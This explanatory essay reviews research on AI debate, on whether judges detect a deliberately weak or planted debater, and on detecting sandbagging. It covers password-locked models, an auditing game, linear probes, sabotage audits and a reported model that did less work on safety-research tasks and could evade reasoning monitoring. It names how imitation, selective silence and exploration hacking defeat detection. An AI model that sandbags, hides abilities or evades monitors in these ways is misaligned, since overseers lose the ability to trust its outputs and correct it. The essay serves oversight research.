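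AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models had probably learned many of the facts in training, so they had less to learn from a debate.

The researchers also prompted AI judges to start with a true or false belief about the general topic. For Claude Sonnet 4, debate tended to reinforce the belief. Accuracy rose from 91% to 93% among judges given the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% among those given the false one. Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% with the true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% with the false one. Some other models behaved differently; with Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, debate raised accuracy from 4% to 20% among judges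 given the false belief. The prompts told the judges both to keep to their assigned perspective and to revise it for good reasons, so these figures may partly reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions.

Using a panel of AI judges could reduce accuracy. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, as judges in the minority gave way to the majority whether or not the majority was right. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models. Those judges were also assigned different personas, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models. As with the human judges, neither debater was built to lose.

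### Opponents who openly play a part

Psychologists have studied a different kind of arranged opposition, the devil's advocate, who is assigned to argue against a group's view. The group normally knows about the assignment, whereas the parties to a collusive lawsuit hide their shared aim.

In Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes how she and three graduate students first compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters. People sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and communicated by computer. One group had no dissent, one had a sincere dissenter and one had a devil's advocate. The computers let the researchers keep the arguments the same, so any difference would come from what people believed about the person making them.

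Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison the devil's advocate seemed mainly to prompt people to shore up the view they already held. That study had left the advocate's own opinion unknown, so the 2001 experiment compared a sincere dissenter with advocates whose real opinion agreed with the role, contradicted it or remained unknown. Judged by the number and quality of solutions people came up with, the sincere dissenter did better than every kind of advocate, including one who was known to believe the argument. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that real disagreement stimulates other people's thinking and that people cannot argue properly with someone who is pretending.

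Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found a similar pattern among 201 employees and managers. Groups of three whose members really disagreed searched for information less one-sidedly than groups that used a devil's advocate. The researchers created real dissent by choosing people with different opinions, so the sincere dissenters may also have had better arguments. This experiment is therefore weaker evidence that sincerity itself makes the difference.

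These experiments cannot show whether a judge would notice an opponent who secretly held back. Nemeth's first study kept the arguments the same and changed what the group believed about the dissenter. In a stacked debate, the arguments get worse while the judge still believes the contest is real.

They do suggest that people respond to the arrangement once they know about it, though perhaps not in the way a safety reviewer should. Suppose the company admits that it told its second model to argue against the product, but doesn't mention that it also told the model to argue weakly. The reviewer might then take the objections less seriously, even the good ones, and become more attached to a favourable first impression. AI debaters usually argue for assigned answers, so even an honest debate may have this problem to some extent. However, the psychologists measured how people thought and searched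 for information in groups, and a judge choosing between two answers may behave differently.

### Weakened arguments and straw men

A weak opponent might also affect the judge after the debate is over. In the early 1960s, the social psychologist William McGuire and his colleagues studied beliefs people had rarely heard questioned, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. People who had read mild attacks on such a belief, together with rebuttals, were later harder to sway with a stronger attack. McGuire compared this to inoculation, in which a weakened virus prepares the body for the real one.

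A stacked debate is similar in that the weak side raises feeble objections and the favoured side rebuts them. If it has the same effect, the company's reviewer might approve the coding assistant and then be slower to change course when a customer points out that nobody tested the programs that handle passwords. This is uncertain because McGuire's participants already held the beliefs firmly and were not deciding between two sides. They also had no reason to think the mild attacks came from an opponent who was holding back, and the experiments measured their later resistance, not their suspicions.

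The detective debates offer a little evidence on whether judges notice a straw man, an argument that attacks a distorted version of the other side's view. It was one of seven fallacies that Liu and colleagues used. Of the 76 people who read a debate in which one side relied on a fallacy, 54% reported bias, 24% correctly named the biased side and 8% picked the correct description of what it was doing. Nobody had warned them that a side might argue this way. Wordiness was easier to spot, and 35% correctly named the side responsible. The figures for fallacies combine all seven, so people may be better or worse at recognising straw men.

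The readers of those debates at least saw both sides, so they could check a distorted version of an argument against the original. The company's reviewer could not do this if the second model had been assigned an absurd position, because the transcript would contain no sensible version to compare it with.

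## Whether AI judges notice a side that was built to lose

Suppose the company sends its transcript to an AI model instead of a human reviewer. The model might reach the right verdict about the coding assistant, notice that the second debater argued badly, or infer that this debater was trying to lose. A judge can do one of these without the others. For example, a judge that knows a lot about software security could reject a false claim without considering the opponent's arguments. Another might notice that the objections were weak but attribute this to a lack of skill, or assume there were no stronger objections to make.

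To test this directly, researchers would show AI judges a mix of honest and rigged debates and ask which debaters were holding back. Related experiments have measured judges' verdicts, how they reached them, and the quality of the arguments. The debaters in those experiments were trying to win or to be right, so the results are evidence about accidental weakness or a missing opponent, but they can't show whether a model would recognise that a debater was trying to lose.

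### A critic and a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how AI judges treat an opponent. In their experiments, a proposer answered a problem, a critic running on the same model said whether it agreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. Some problems came from programming contests, where a program is correct if it passes hidden tests. The rest came from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from example coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

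The judge saw the whole problem and the whole answer, so it could in principle have checked everything itself. The company's reviewer, who has not seen the full test report, is in a worse position. The critics were also free to agree with the proposer. In the programming tasks, they were told they would win by assessing the answer correctly, even if that meant agreeing.

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its answer and there was no critic. Most answers were right, so a judge could achieve high accuracy by approving nearly everything. To avoid rewarding this, the researchers computed one score for how well the judge identified right answers and another for how well it identified wrong ones, then averaged the two. Each score is

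2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*),

where *a* is the number of answers the judge correctly put in the category, *b* the number it wrongly put there and *c* the number it wrongly left out. A judge that approves everything scores zero on wrong answers. The average is called macro-F1.

The researchers tested five pairs of models. The Qwen models come from Alibaba, Gemini from Google and gpt-oss from OpenAI. The last two columns of the table show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own, such as tracing the program or deriving the rule. Each range covers two set-ups, one with the debaters' later speeches and one without.

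| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Checking without a critic | Checking with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | +14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grids | +15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
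| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

Debate helped the first three judges, mostly by making them approve fewer wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, approved a wrong answer on 18.3% of problems in consultancy and 8.3% in debate. The gains for the last two judges are too small to distinguish from zero, although the experiment could have missed a real gain of three to five points.

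According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only if the critic is better at marking answers than the judge is alone and the judge checks what the critic says. Both conditions held in the three pairs where debate helped, and neither held in the other two. In all five pairs, a model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage was not enough by itself.

The explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs. The two failures involved some of the weaker models, so lower general ability might have caused them. A single AI reviewer, Claude Opus, labelled the checking, and no human verified its labels. Each percentage for the programming tasks is based on 51 to 89 verdicts and could be off by 10 to 13 points, but the fall for gpt-oss is much larger than that.

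### Judges that check less when a critic is present

Human judges may search less carefully if they think an opponent is already searching. Something similar seems to have happened to gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B, which did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken but reached the right verdict about as often. The AI reviewer also described 30 to 75% of Qwen3-4B's correct rejections as lucky, because the judge had done nothing to justify rejecting the answer. A correct verdict is therefore poor evidence that a judge examined the arguments.

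In one debate, gpt-oss-20B judged a short program that should print 1 when its input is 0. The critic correctly objected that it doesn't, though it said the program prints 0 when the real output is 4. The judge then wrote a table of tests that relied on a special rule for 0 that isn't in the code. It dismissed the objection and approved the program with a confidence of 0.99. Someone who saw only the verdict might have concluded that the critic had nothing useful to say.

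An objection is much more useful to a judge that runs its own tests. Another program was supposed to reject impossible requests for a tree, a branching structure of connected points, but it let some through. When Qwen3.5-35B was given only the program, it ran the examples supplied with the problem and approved the program. In the debate, the critic explained that a certain total can never be less than 2*n* − 1 for a tree with *n* points. The judge then tried three points and a total of three, which neither debater had tested. The program accepted the request, even though the smallest possible total for three points is five.

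Sometimes a judge can use an objection that the critic has dropped. In a grid puzzle, the critic objected that the answer contained a duplicate of the input, then gave up the point. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, went back to the objection, compared it with the examples and rejected the answer, which had 165 wrong cells. A half-hearted opponent might help a judge like this by accident, but only if it mentions the problem, and the company's second model never mentions passwords.

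### What a planted critic might change

In the three pairs where debate helped in Elasky and colleagues' study, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's own. A critic that marks answers well is then a great help, but a bad one might pull the judge's score down to its own. The study did not plant a bad critic, but its results suggest looking for such a drop when someone does.

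Whether a planted critic would leave an AI judge worse off than in consultancy depends on how the judge used the critic. If the judge treated objections as leads to check for itself, a planted critic would deprive it of those leads, and it might do about as well as in consultancy. If it also took the critic's agreement as reassurance, it could do worse.

The high rates of checking favour the milder possibility, but those rates are for correct verdicts. In 89 to 100% of the wrong approvals on grid puzzles, the judge had accepted the proposer's account of the rule and worked within it. An honest critic can offer a different rule for comparison, but a planted one would leave the proposer's rule unchallenged.

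The results for gpt-oss-20B are harder to interpret. If it relied on the critic to do the checking, its score should fall with a planted critic, because nobody would be checking. If it mostly ignored the critic, planting one would make little difference. About 92% of its verdicts were the same in debate as in consultancy, and the debate about input 0 also suggests that it ignored good objections. Testing whether its verdicts change with a critic that always agrees would help settle the question.

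Another experiment shows that adding a speaker doesn't help if that speaker doesn't test the answer. In the programming tasks, the researchers added a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own program without seeing the first one. This gave Qwen3.5-35B no reliable benefit and lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 5.6 points. A planted critic wouldn't test the answer either, and it would have the added disadvantage of appearing to have tested it.

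Longer debates may not help much either. In the three successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases whether it saw the whole debate or only the proposer's answer and the critic's first assessment. A critic that hides a flaw in its first assessment has probably already had most of its effect on the verdict.

In the company's debate, a careful judge could check each of the second model's objections, correctly find that none matters, and end up more confident in the claim. A judge that checks only the objections a critic raises, without looking for problems itself, can miss the ones the critic leaves out.

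### Judges that know enough to manage alone

A stronger judge benefits less from a critic. Elasky and colleagues repeated the judging for one pair with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. It scored 0.81 in consultancy, compared with 0.69 for the smaller judge, while the score in debate stayed at about 0.84. The gain from debate therefore shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. A planted critic would probably also do less harm to this judge's verdicts, because the judge gets most answers right without help, but that would not reveal that the critic was planted.

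Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, also found that AI judges can reach accurate verdicts after a debate. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time and AI judges 69.8%. AI judges given personas that imitated particular kinds of people and their views on COVID-19 were right 78.5% of the time. Some of this accuracy may come from facts in the judge models' training data rather than from the debates. Because both debaters were the same model, the figures don't show whether a judge would have noticed if one had been weaker.

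The human part of the study better shows what happens when nobody opposes a false claim. The researchers chose 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancies. In 140 of the consultancies, the judge began with the right answer and heard the consultant argue for the wrong one. The judge still had the right answer at the end in only 49.3% of these.

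People's confidence was also less accurate after consultancies, in which they heard only one adviser, than after debates. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debates. After consultancies it was 0.335, worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by always saying 50%.

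### Testing the critic against the judge

Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit before anyone relies on debate. The organiser collects problems of the relevant kind with known answers. The judge and the critic separately mark the same set of proposed answers, and the organiser compares their scores. The organiser also looks at whether the judge checks what the critic says. Debate is worth using only if the critic scores better than the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims.

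This audit would easily detect a critic that agrees with everything. On the programming problems, such a critic would have a macro-F1 of about 0.42, well below the 0.66 that Qwen3.5-35B achieved from the answers alone. Accuracy would show the problem much less clearly, because the critic would still be right about 74% of the answers, compared with 78% for the judge.

A critic that withheld only some of its objections would be harder to catch. The honest critic in that pair had a macro-F1 of about 0.86, calculated from its error rates on each kind of answer. It could have kept quiet about roughly half of the wrong answers it caught and still matched the judge's 0.66. With a simpler prompt, the judge alone scored 0.75, but even then the critic could have kept quiet about roughly a third. The company's second model could therefore pass by objecting to most faulty programs but staying silent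 about those that handle passwords. Its score would barely drop if the audit included few such programs.

The audit measures how well a critic performs, so a low score could mean that the critic is either unable or unwilling to do better. The difference may not matter much when deciding whether to use this critic, but it matters more if the organiser wants to know whether the same model will behave differently elsewhere.

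An audit can also replace the invented 90% and 20% in the Bayes' rule calculation with measured rates. The critics in these experiments agreed with 84 to 99% of right answers and 22 to 53% of wrong ones. A critic's agreement should therefore multiply the odds that an answer is right by 1.8 to 4.5, depending on the pair. The invented rates gave 4.5, the same as the most informative of these critics.

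A single debate is also weak evidence of a critic's intent, because honest critics agreed with 67 to 82% of all answers. A judge who began with a 30% probability that the critic would approve anything should raise it only to between 34 and 39% after seeing it agree once. A long record is stronger evidence. If the answers are equally difficult and the critic's assessments are independent, even the most agreeable of these honest critics would approve twenty in a row less than 2% of the time. A planted critic could avoid being exposed this way by objecting now and then.

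### AI ratings of poor arguments

Recognising a bad argument is a different skill from checking an answer. Liu and colleagues' detective debates offer some evidence on this skill, because the researchers used AI models to vet the debates before people read them. In 16 of the debates, one side had instructions to rely on a fallacy, such as a straw man that still sounded plausible.

An AI judge rated both sides of every debate on six qualities, including evidence and argumentation, each worth up to five points. To pass, a debate needed at least 27 of 30 points for each side. All 16 debates passed, so a side that relied on a fallacy throughout lost at most three points for it. The researchers rewrote failed debates until they passed, so the judge may have given earlier versions lower scores. Still, a high rating from a model doesn't guarantee that an argument is sound.

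Six other AI models then judged each debate. Each model had eight fallacy debates in which it could switch from its original verdict to the side using the fallacy. GPT-5.4 switched in six, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two and Gemini 3.1 Pro in one. These counts don't measure how often fallacies persuade AI judges, because the researchers kept only debates that had swayed at least one of these models. Each model also judged each debate only once, so some switches may be due to chance.

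The models had to give a verdict, a confidence rating and a reason of at most 25 words. Nobody asked them whether either side had argued unfairly, so a model that changed its verdict may or may not have noticed the fallacy. The seven kinds of fallacy, taken together, moved human judges' verdicts 7.1 percentage points towards the side using them, but the margin of error runs from 3.9 points away from that side to 18.0 points towards it.

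### Debaters who argue against their own position

A debate can become unequal unintentionally if one model has to defend an answer it would not normally give. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied this with moral dilemmas and questions that have no agreed answer. They asked four models each question five times and took the most common answer as the model's belief. They also reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145 of 300.

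The models then debated one another, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. They were more persuasive when they argued for the answer they had given beforehand. Carro and colleagues also had GPT-5-chat compare pairs of arguments by the same model about the same question, one for the model's earlier answer and one against it. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the argument against the earlier answer more highly, especially for clarity and relevance.

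So the side less likely to persuade the judge could also have the better-rated arguments. Having a model grade each side's arguments is therefore an unreliable way to detect weakness, because the grades might favour the disadvantaged side. A planted debater might likewise write clear, relevant prose and still leave out the argument that matters. The study doesn't show this directly, because its debaters were trying to persuade the judge.

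The difference in persuasiveness may have another explanation. Some dilemmas have an answer that is easier to defend, and the models and the judge may both have preferred that answer for this reason. Carro and colleagues had the models argue both answers, which helps separate a debater's skill from the side it was given. But if the debaters and the judge shared a view, the debaters would still appear more persuasive when defending it. And since the questions had no right answers, the experiment can't show whether the difference in persuasiveness led to more mistakes.

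Letting debaters choose their answers may not solve the problem. Before some debates, the researchers described the judge to a model as someone likely to disagree with its earlier answer. The model tended to switch to the position this judge would like.

Speaking second was another accidental advantage when the debaters took turns, perhaps because the second speaker could answer the first speaker's latest argument and had the last word. The human judges in the detective debates favoured the first speaker instead. So an order that seems fair with human judges may not be fair with AI judges.

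### Honest failures that resemble sabotage

A judge that notices a terrible argument should be slow to infer that the debater meant to lose. In Elasky and colleagues' trial debate about a mathematics problem, the proposer gave the wrong answer, 300, and the critic declared the reasoning sound and the arithmetic verified. Nobody had told the critic to approve the answer, but a critic told to do so might have written much the same thing.

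Honest critics can also repeat an error after the proposer corrects it. One rejected a correct grid because it misread a 6 as a 7, and it made the same mistake after the proposer quoted the row again. Another skipped a step when tracing a correct program and repeated the faulty trace after the proposer pointed out the omission. A judge looking for bad faith could easily mistake these errors for it.

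In all five pairs, critics missed flaws more often than they raised mistaken objections. On the grid puzzles, they rejected a right answer in at most 1.7% of cases but approved a wrong one in 8 to 20%. A planted critic that lets a wrong answer through would therefore make the same mistake that honest critics make most often.

Telling a judge to be more suspicious may also lower its scores. The judge's original instructions for evaluating programs warned that proposers have a strong incentive to deny bugs, and told the judge not to simply trust either side. When the researchers removed this warning and several other instructions about verification, Qwen3.5-35B scored about eight points higher in consultancy. The same change lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores by two to seven points, although badly formatted verdicts may explain part of the drop.

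Under the original instructions, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, sometimes invented faults. In one debate, the proposer and critic both correctly described how a program worked, but the judge rejected the program, claiming that it would overwrite the last item in a list. The line just before the one it objected to prevents this. The instructions did not mention that a critic might want to lose. A judge told to look for that could make the same kind of mistake and accuse an honest critic of sabotage.

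## Telling deliberate weakness from real weakness

Honest critics sometimes fail in ways that look like sabotage. A capable debater can also imitate honest failure, and if the imitation is exact, nobody can detect it from transcripts.

Suppose the company's second model is good at finding security holes, and the company trains it to argue exactly as a much less able model would. Let *P*(*t*) be the probability that the trained model produces transcript *t*, and *Q*(*t*) the probability that the less able model does. If *P*(*t*) = *Q*(*t*) for every transcript, then for any set *A* of transcripts that a judge might find suspicious,

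*P*(*A*) = *Q*(*A*).

If deliberately weak debaters argue exactly like debaters who really are that weak, a judge who catches 90% of the imitators must also accuse 90% of the really weak debaters. A more skilled judge would face the same limit, as would one who read a thousand debates.

In practice, a model's imitation of a less able one is imperfect. If *P*(*A*) and *Q*(*A*) differ by at most δ for every *A*, the judge's rate of catching imitators can exceed its rate of false accusations by at most δ after one debate, and by at most *n*δ after *n* independent debates. With δ at 0.01, the difference after twenty debates is at most 20 percentage points. Even to achieve that, the judge would need to know what the less able model's transcripts look like.

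A reviewer with outside knowledge can do better. Someone who knew that the second model usually finds gaps like the one in the company's tests would be suspicious if it missed this one. Access to the debater helps too. Even if the prompt contains no instruction to lose, an investigator can change the prompt, examine the model's internal activity or train the model further. A model that is hiding an ability may react differently to these interventions than one that lacks it.

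### Abilities locked behind a password

Researchers studying hidden abilities need models known to have them. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made such models by training them to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model otherwise. Anyone with the password can confirm that the model has the ability, even though it performs weakly for everyone else.

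The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password. On tasks that called for long answers, such as programming and mathematics, further training on a single good answer often restored most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples.

### The 2025 auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) tested whether investigators could find models that were deliberately weak. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. They set up a game between two teams, in which the red team trained some of the models to underperform deliberately and the other team tried to identify them. The models answered test questions and did not debate.

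The red team built five models and chose the tests. Two sandbagged unless given a password, and each had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password on at least one test. The other three were benign, and none could score more than five points below the model it was made from. The red team could also give any model harmless odd habits.

The blue team, of three or four people, did not know which of the five models were sandbagging. They could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta that they knew to be benign, but could not compare the five models' scores with one another. They had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internals, then another 80 in which they could also train the models. To win, they had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each benign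 model.

| Model | What the red team had made | Blue team's probability of sandbagging after 160 hours | After 80 more hours, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking challenges; overuses double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign; overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign; sometimes switches language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
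| Yew | Benign; a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. They would have got three right by calling every model benign. Their first report called Cedar "the only model that should be deployed". Their high figures may exaggerate how suspicious they were, because the rules gave them a reason to go above 90%.

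### Why reading the transcripts failed

Cedar came close to the perfect imitator. The red team trained it to match the probability that Llama-3.1-8B gives to each possible next word or part of a word, which is a closer imitation than copying finished answers. In one test question, Cedar had to count the musical instruments in a list that also included a couch and four chairs. It made a list much like the small model's, and both miscounted, with Cedar reaching 8 and the small model 6. When given its password, Cedar gave the correct answer, 11. The red team had never trained it on questions of this kind, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts.

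In an earlier trial game, the red team trained a sandbagger to behave as if it had been told to underperform. It sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes, and the blue team caught it by reading transcripts. The company's second model has an instruction to argue weakly, so it might give itself away in a similar way, though imitation training would make it harder to catch.

The benign models' odd habits caused false alarms. An AI agent that read Baobab's transcripts found garbled calculations and suggested that Baobab's score of 49.9% on difficult science questions might be an attempt to look neither weak nor strong. The blue team also suspected Yew because it kept repeating commands that had already failed. Yew was a small model padded to look larger, and the team expected better from a model of its apparent size. In the trial game, where the benign models had no such habits, the team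 accused none of them.

Changing the prompt did not reliably distinguish sandbagging from real weakness. The blue team tried a range of prompts, including Bible verses, hoping that a sandbagger would improve unusually sharply. Oak's results on the hacking challenges correctly made them more suspicious of it, but benign models often improved just as much, and Cedar improved less than Yew.

Questioning the models did not expose the sandbaggers either, since they incriminated themselves no more often than the benign models did. *Did you lie?*, a 2026 study, tested various models with eleven yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. The ordinary Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on three and Llama-3.1-8B on six. A reviewer who asks a debater whether it is trying should give little weight to the answer.

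A model that underperforms selectively may be easier to detect than one that underperforms uniformly. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes a statistic for checking whether a model's pattern of successes and failures fits any genuine level of ability. At a setting that falsely flagged 10% of genuine models, it caught between 80% and 100% of runs in which a model underperformed on targeted items. When the model underperformed uniformly, it caught about 20% of runs in two of three set-ups and 70% in the third. Each figure rests on only 10 or 11 runs, but the difference is expected under the imitation argument, since a model that is uniformly worse looks much like a less able one.

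### What the models' internals revealed

The blue team also used linear probes, simple classifiers that look for a pattern in the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The team trained the probes on the numbers each model computed while pretending to be an honest or a dishonest character, then checked for the dishonest pattern during the tests.

The probes worked on Cedar. They scored it higher than Llama-3.1-8B on many tests, even though the two models' answers looked alike. Analysis after the game showed that Cedar's probe scores generally fell when it received its password. Cedar had imitated the weaker model's answers without reproducing its internal activity.

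But the blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on this. Baobab's double negatives repeatedly triggered the probes, and the team had no clean way to correct for that. Maple's scores looked high because the team had compared them with too narrow a sample of ordinary conversation. Oak's probe did not respond even when the team told the model to sandbag, so the team rightly ignored it. The rules barred the red team from training its models directly against the probes, and an organiser without this restriction might defeat the probes more thoroughly.

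*Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems in small models solving mathematics questions. Probes flagged 99% of examples from harmless models, and a text-based audit performed near chance after two rounds of retraining against it.

In a debate, a probe for dishonesty could also flag the wrong side. A debater assigned a false answer may lie while trying hard to win, while the company's second model only has to leave out the best objection to lose on purpose. The red team had chosen tic-tac-toe and the hacking challenges partly because it expected probes to work less well where a model could fail without making false statements.

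### Restoring an ability without finding the culprit

In the second phase, the blue team repeatedly trained the suspect model on a transcript of a stronger model solving one question from a test. They used only one transcript because they expected a benign model to learn little from it, whereas a sandbagger might recover an ability it already had.

This restored Cedar's full performance, with larger gains on the tests where it had held back more. The team failed to detect Oak's deliberate weakness because they ran out of time to train it on a hacking challenge. Training it on other tasks hadn't improved its performance on the challenges, which made the team less suspicious. Later analysis showed that training on one correct hacking transcript would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

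However, benign models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the team kept believing it was sandbagging. Even the trusted Llama-3.1-8B gained 10 points on one set of reasoning questions. Tic-tac-toe was especially misleading because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration. The size of a gain was also a poor measure of how much a model had held back. Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, much less than the training did.

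If a model improves after training on a demonstration, it may have been hiding the ability, or it may have learned from the demonstration how to approach the task. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers focus for now on removing possible sandbagging, since that is easier than proving it.

This might be enough for a reviewer who only needs a fair contest. If training can bring the second model up to its full ability, the reviewer can rerun the debate without knowing why the model was weak the first time. Replacing the model might be even simpler.

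But a reviewer deciding whether to trust the company has a reason to want proof of rigging. If organisers rig debates about false claims more often than debates about true ones, that proof is also evidence against the claim, as in the earlier calculation. A stronger second debate doesn't provide that evidence or show whether the company rigged its previous debates.

A password can prove that a model performs worse under certain conditions, but an investigator would need other evidence to find out who arranged this and why. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model is willing to sandbag. The researchers train a model to believe that a harmless test measures a dangerous ability, then check whether its score falls. This can show that the model is willing to sandbag, but not that it did so on a particular occasion.

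### From test questions to arguments

The blue team could measure a restored ability by counting correct answers, because the game's tests had answer keys. Counting wins is a poor substitute in a debate about the coding assistant, which has no answer key, because a debater on the wrong side should lose.

The experiment closest to a debate, by Greenblatt and colleagues, tested criticism of computer programs. They had GPT-4 put a mistake into working programs and explain it, then trained password-locked models to hide their ability to find such mistakes. Training on GPT-4's explanations quickly improved the locked models' criticisms, but never to the level they reached with the password. Training on the unlocked model's criticisms did bring them to that level. Training could therefore remove the lock, but investigators would have needed examples that suited the model. The scoring was also rough,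 since it measured how closely a criticism resembled GPT-4's explanation.

When there are no good examples to copy, an investigator can have the model produce many attempts, grade them and train it on the best. In the same study, this recovered most of the locked model's ability to write and criticise programs, provided its initial attempts were good enough. It worked much less well in mathematics when the model started out very weak, because there were too few good attempts to reward. A planted debater could cause the same failure by never mentioning programs that handle passwords, which would be an example of exploration hacking.

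Greenblatt and colleagues found that training a model on one locked subject usually unlocked others, even when each had its own password. Training on a subject that had never been locked was not very effective, which fits the failure to restore Oak's hacking ability by training it on other tasks. If the company's model hides only what it knows about one kind of security hole, teaching it to criticise other parts of the product may not bring out that knowledge. An investigator could show it an example of the missing objection, but would first have to think of that objection without the model's help.

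Selective weakness may therefore be harder to train away than broad weakness, although the study of response patterns suggests it is easier to spot in test results. A single debate contains too few separate attempts for this comparison, so the reviewer would need results from many debates.

The game leaves a lot of uncertainty because both sandbaggers in the final round came from the same Llama model and only one team investigated them. That team could not play again once it knew the answers. In an earlier game, which *AuditBench* (2026) contrasts with this one, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective, so failure in one kind of investigation doesn't mean every hidden behaviour will escape notice.

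It is also unclear whether real sandbaggers would be easier or harder to find. In a commentary on the game, Taylor and Bloom point out that password-locked models can fail without working out when or how to do so. A model that had to plan its failure might reveal the plan in its written reasoning, but it might also resist attempts to train the behaviour away.

Relying on written reasoning is risky with recent models. OpenAI reports in the GPT-6 Astra system card, its account of the model's safety testing, that models of this class could evade monitoring of their reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to. Transformer, an AI news publication, quotes the company as concluding that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

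### Audits of open-ended work

Investigators do better against a model that makes no effort to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it, and cleared two benign models.

A skilled saboteur who conceals the sabotage is much harder to catch. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had a human researcher investigate ten open-ended questions, first honestly and then aiming for a wrong conclusion. This produced 10 honest projects and 12 sabotaged ones. Twenty-five auditors carried out 104 audits, each with 90 minutes of working time. They could see the researcher's files and commands, use AI assistants and run their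 own experiments.

When an audit of a sabotaged project was compared with an audit of an honest one, both chosen at random, the sabotaged project had the higher suspicion rating 59% of the time, which is not reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers counted a rating of at least 54% as an accusation, the auditors caught 51% of the sabotage but also accused 31% of the honest work. A reviewer who initially thought there was a 30% chance of sabotage should therefore raise that estimate only to about 41% after an accusation.

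Two AI auditors, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, may have done better than humans. They gave the sabotaged project the higher rating 74% and 73% of the time, respectively, without being able to run experiments, but their lead could be due to chance.

Auditors had even more trouble working out what the saboteur had done. They fully identified a given act of sabotage only 17% of the time, and for 16 of the 33 acts, no human auditor identified the sabotage even partly. Honest research also contains bugs, dead ends and questionable choices, so finding a flaw didn't prove sabotage. Unexpected results were weak evidence too, because researchers who tried to predict the results of six of the projects got only about 40% of their predictions fully right.

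The saboteur in this study was a person trying to mislead with false research, which is a different task from deliberately losing an argument. Still, the auditors had far more information than a judge who sees only a debate transcript.

Investigators can make a more direct comparison when they control the task. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did less work on programming tasks when they looked like AI safety research. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the researchers kept the technical content the same and changed only names, comments and documentation, so that each task looked like either safety research or research into improving AI abilities. Astra completed 10% of the items on a hidden scoring list in the safety version and 16% in the other. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

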